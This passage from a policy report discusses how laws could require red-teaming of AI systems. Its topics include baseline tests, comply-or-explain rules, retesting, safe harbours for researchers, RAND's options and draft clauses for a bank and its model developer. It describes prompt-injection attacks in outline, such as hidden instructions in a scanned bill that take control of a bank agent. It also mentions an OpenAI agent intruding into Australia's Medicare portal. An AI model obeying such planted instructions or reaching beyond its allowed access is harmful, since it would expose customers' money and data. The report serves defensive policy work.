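Under this arrangement, every firm runs the same basic tests and adds others of its own design. Mitch and colleagues sketch a version in which a regulator specifies baseline controls for all covered AI developers. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to achieve broader outcomes, using whatever methods work, such as keeping skilled state-backed attackers from stealing or tampering with model weights.

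Firms must pay for the minimum set of tests even where it does little good, such as when their assistant has no access to anything valuable. The more serious danger is that managers pay for these tests, which an inspector can easily check, and neglect the open-ended testing. Drafters can make this neglect harder by requiring separate evidence of the open-ended testing, such as the hours testers spent and the new attacks they devised.

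### Comply or explain

A rule can let a firm either follow the published method or explain in writing why another one achieves the same aim. British listed companies have applied their corporate governance code this way since the 1990s, with shareholders judging the explanations. The payment-card industry's standard also accepts alternative security measures if a business can show that they meet the same objective. Under such a rule, an AI developer with a better test than the published one could use it instead.

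However, the regulator needs enough specialists to assess the explanations. If a rule covers 1,000 firms, 300 of them depart from the method, and one specialist can properly assess 50 explanations a year, the regulator needs six specialists. With two, it can assess only a third of the explanations, and firms will soon learn that they can get by with a paragraph copied from a competitor. The rule can limit the damage by allowing no exceptions to the minimum and by making each explanation lapse after a year.

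### Retesting when something changes

A yearly deadline is easy to check, but the risk can change at any time. If a firm tests every January and a weakness appears on a random day, the next test is six months away on average. An event-based rule requires a test before a new model, tool or permission goes live, and another soon after somebody discovers a new type of attack. Under a plan by Mitch and colleagues, authorisations for models used by federal agencies would last for a set period, such as two years, but a major model update would require a reassessment.

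Firms would find the cost harder to predict and might need testers at short notice. They would also have a reason to call a major update minor. A pre-approved change plan, like those the FDA accepts for medical devices, can settle some disputes over which updates are major in advance. An event also can't trigger a test if nobody notices it. Baker cites an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to detect and disclose. A yearly test is therefore still useful as a backstop.

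### Review dates and expiry dates

A review clause requires the government to re-examine a rule by a set date, while an expiry clause ends the rule unless the legislature renews it. The opposition's Ben Spencer proposed giving the UK government 12 months after the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becomes law to review whether security researchers need a legal defence, according to TheyWorkForYou's record of a February parliamentary debate, *New Clause 18* (2026).

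A review does not oblige anyone to act on it. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, says the government announced a review of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in May 2021. In 2023 a review led by Patrick Vallance recommended a statutory defence for researchers. In January 2025 Vallance, by then a minister, rejected amendments on the subject because they might create a loophole.

An expiry date is meant to force a decision, but the legislature may fail to make one, as happened when the government's power to enforce the chemical-plant rules lapsed in 2023. Letting only the testing method expire is safer. If the regulator doesn't renew its list of attacks by the deadline, the list lapses, but the statutory duty remains and each firm has to justify its own tests.

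### Protection for uninvited testers

Outside researchers may find a new attack before the developer or the regulator does, but they can break the law by looking for it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes an open letter from March 2024 in which more than 350 researchers and advocates pointed out that people who test ordinary software benefit from company promises, established disclosure norms and Justice Department safeguards, while AI safety researchers have no comparable protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the US Copyright Office did not grant AI researchers an exemption. Someone who bypasses encryption to study a model's racial bias, rather than its security, could still be breaking copyright law.

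Companies can offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow certain rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes requiring researchers to preserve privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard version for companies to adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Making such a promise requires little of a company beyond handling more reports. But it binds only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor could still bring charges.

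A statutory defence would bind prosecutors too, but only for the conduct and people it covers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that the British government planned to protect only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, before confirming it was real. They would also have to be British nationals, do the tests personally, and hold an accreditation that about 300 people have, roughly 0.4 per cent of the country's security professionals. The plan did not address testing by AI agents.

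This defence would not cover a researcher who hid instructions in an email to see whether a bank's AI assistant would follow them, because sending an email is not scanning. The government is reportedly worried that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry representatives reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. A defence based on conduct, such as taking no more data than necessary and reporting the flaw promptly, would exclude most criminals without excluding amateurs.

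### RAND's four options

Someone also has to run the system the legislature chooses. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of getting frontier developers to protect their models against theft, misuse and tampering.

| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting industry's burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law binds all developers of high-risk models | High | High | Low |
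| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet security standards before federal agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium writes standards and certifies developers that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers choose their own practices and can draw on government intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | High |

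The first option combines several of the methods already described. It sorts developers by the computing power they use in training, and a board can change the thresholds. In the illustrative version, developers that use more than 10^26 operations undergo regular audits and penetration tests by the government, while those that use fewer than 10^23 register their models and certify their own compliance with the baseline. Fines start at $100,000 for faults such as missing documents and rise to $10 million or more for critical violations, capped at a percentage of revenue.

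The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements. The researchers drew on case studies, published literature and 17 interviews from early 2025, relatively few of them with current employees of AI companies. The ratings also depend on how the question is worded, since the report elsewhere calls the burden of industry-led certification "moderate". They are most useful for showing that the options reaching the most developers and demanding the most security also cost industry the most.

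### One duty for a bank and another for its supplier

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service agent on another company's model. The agent reads customers' messages and uploaded documents, looks up their accounts and prepares payments. The bank decides what the agent can access, but only the model's developer can change the model, so each needs its own duty. The wording and figures in both drafts are invented.

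| Clause for the bank | Fixed or open | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bank shall take effective measures to stop anyone using the agent to see another customer's data or move money without authority. | Open | Attackers will find routes that the drafters did not foresee |
| Software outside the model shall block every payment until the customer confirms it in the banking app. | Fixed | The block does not depend on recognising an attack, and an inspector can test it quickly |
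| Before launch, the bank shall run the regulator's current list of known attacks and repair or explain each failure. | Fixed duty, changeable list | The regulator can update this cheap minimum without a new law |
| Testers who know the defences shall spend at least ten working days designing new attacks. | Fixed time, open attacks | The bank can't get by with an afternoon's work, and the testers can follow what they find |
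| The bank may replace the ten-day exercise if it explains why another method is at least as thorough. | Open | Somebody may invent a better method |
| The bank shall retest before a new model, tool or permission goes live, within 14 days of learning of a new type of attack, and at least once a year. | Fixed | A bank in a hurry might otherwise postpone the test |

A large bank could include the agent in the threat-led test that European law already requires of it.

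| Clause for the developer | Fixed or open | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer shall make the model as resistant to hidden instructions as is practicable. | Open | No known technique removes the weakness |
| Before release, testers who know the safeguards shall attack the model, and the developer shall report the attempts, successes and conditions. | Open attacks, fixed report | Attackers adapt, but customers need figures they can compare |
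| The developer shall submit the model, with its safeguards off, to the government's tests of offensive capability. | Fixed duty, changeable test | Government testers can replace a simulated network that has become too easy |
| Before any test of hacking ability, somebody shall try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. Any action outside it shall end the run. | Fixed | The check is cheap and would have caught the fault in Anthropic's four cases |
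| The developer shall give business customers 30 days' notice of a new model, keep the old one available meanwhile, and warn them of a new type of attack within three days of confirming it. | Fixed | The bank may have no other way to learn of these events |

### What happens when an attack or a model is new

Suppose a researcher discovers that instructions hidden from human readers in a scanned utility bill can control the agent. The regulator's list contains no similar attack. The payment block would still work on the first day, unless the manipulated agent persuaded a customer to confirm a fraudulent payment. Customers' data would be less well protected, so the bank might turn off uploads while it investigated.

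The developer has three days from confirming the attack to warn the bank, which then has 14 days to test its agent. The test therefore takes place within 17 days of confirmation. The regulator can add the attack to its list without asking the legislature. The developer must take practicable steps, such as training the model to resist the attack, but it doesn't break the law merely because no complete repair exists. One weakness of the draft is that a developer that investigates slowly also delays the warning. Starting the three days when the developer receives a credible report would be stricter, but would cause some false alarms.

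If the developer replaces the model, it must meet all its testing duties again, including the government's capability test. Results for the old model don't carry over. The bank has 30 days, or about 21 working days, before the developer may withdraw the old model. The ten-day exercise leaves 11 working days for repairs and repeat tests. If the developer gave only a week's notice, the bank would have to switch to an untested model or shut the agent down.

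Testing eight updates a year this thoroughly would take 80 working days. If only two were new models and the other six each needed one day of checks, the total would be 26 days. Urgent security repairs also need an exception, because 30 days' notice would leave a known weakness unfixed in the meantime. FIPS 140 can delay patches in a similar way. Under this exception, the developer could release the repair immediately and the bank could test it within 14 days.

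### Small firms, lawyers and borders

A small company selling a restaurant-booking assistant might prefer a checklist to either draft. If ten days of testing cost £10,000, a bank would hardly notice, but a firm with £200,000 in revenue would spend 5 per cent of it. The burden can drive firms out of a market. Mitch and colleagues report that many small businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, regard American defence-security rules as a significant barrier, and that some have given up defence work.

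A regulator could let such firms comply by completing a short checklist, as long as their product has no access to money or sensitive data. A firm that later gave its assistant access to customers' bank accounts would have to do the full tests. The government could also pay for some of the testing. The National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA already provide free red-teaming to defence contractors.

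Vague duties also favour companies with large legal teams, which can argue about what "practicable" means and can afford to lose. Detailed rules can favour the same companies, because they have the staff to sit on standards committees and the money to meet strict requirements. A regulator can help smaller firms by publishing the explanations it has accepted and rejected, with confidential details removed. A small supplier could then copy an accepted method instead of paying a lawyer to predict what the regulator will accept.

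Different governments may also require different tests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, European and voluntary frameworks for frontier AI. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. They differ on which models and harms they cover and how quickly developers must report incidents. They also differ on outside auditing, which Illinois requires, while California and New York only make developers disclose whether they used it.

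A developer could handle many of these differences by running one thorough set of tests and writing several reports. Governments could make this easier by accepting the same logs and attack records as evidence, while each judges for itself whether the results are good enough. This would not help where fixed tests conflict, or where one government keeps another's testers out. According to Muncaster, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models. By October AISI had resumed its tests, including one of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If a British law made AISI's approval a condition of release, another American ban could stop a model's release in Britain even if nothing was wrong with the model.

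### Regulators without testers

A regulator with no technical staff can check the bank's payment block and the dates of its tests, but it can't judge the quality of the ten-day exercise. Enforcing the open clauses therefore takes experts, and CAISI, the main US testing body, has few resources to hire them. ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, says that NIST received $1.85 billion last year, of which $10 million was for CAISI. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* gives CAISI's budget as $11 million and includes a plan to raise it to $28 million in fiscal year 2027.

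If each specialist cost $250,000 a year (an invented figure), $11 million would pay for 44 people and $28 million for 112, with nothing left for computing. Forty-four is fewer than the 60 needed to put ten evaluators in each company that signed the White House Accord. In 2025 the UK's AISI had an annual budget of around £66 million. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but many worked on matters other than testing.

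CAISI also lacks stable leadership and independence. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). ABC News reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In June, Senator Budd's office had cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Also in June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would give the centre a firmer legal basis, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

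A regulator in this position could first enforce the fixed clauses and have outside assessors, funded by a levy on the firms, judge the open ones. It could also require firms to keep their attacks and logs until it has hired specialists to check them.
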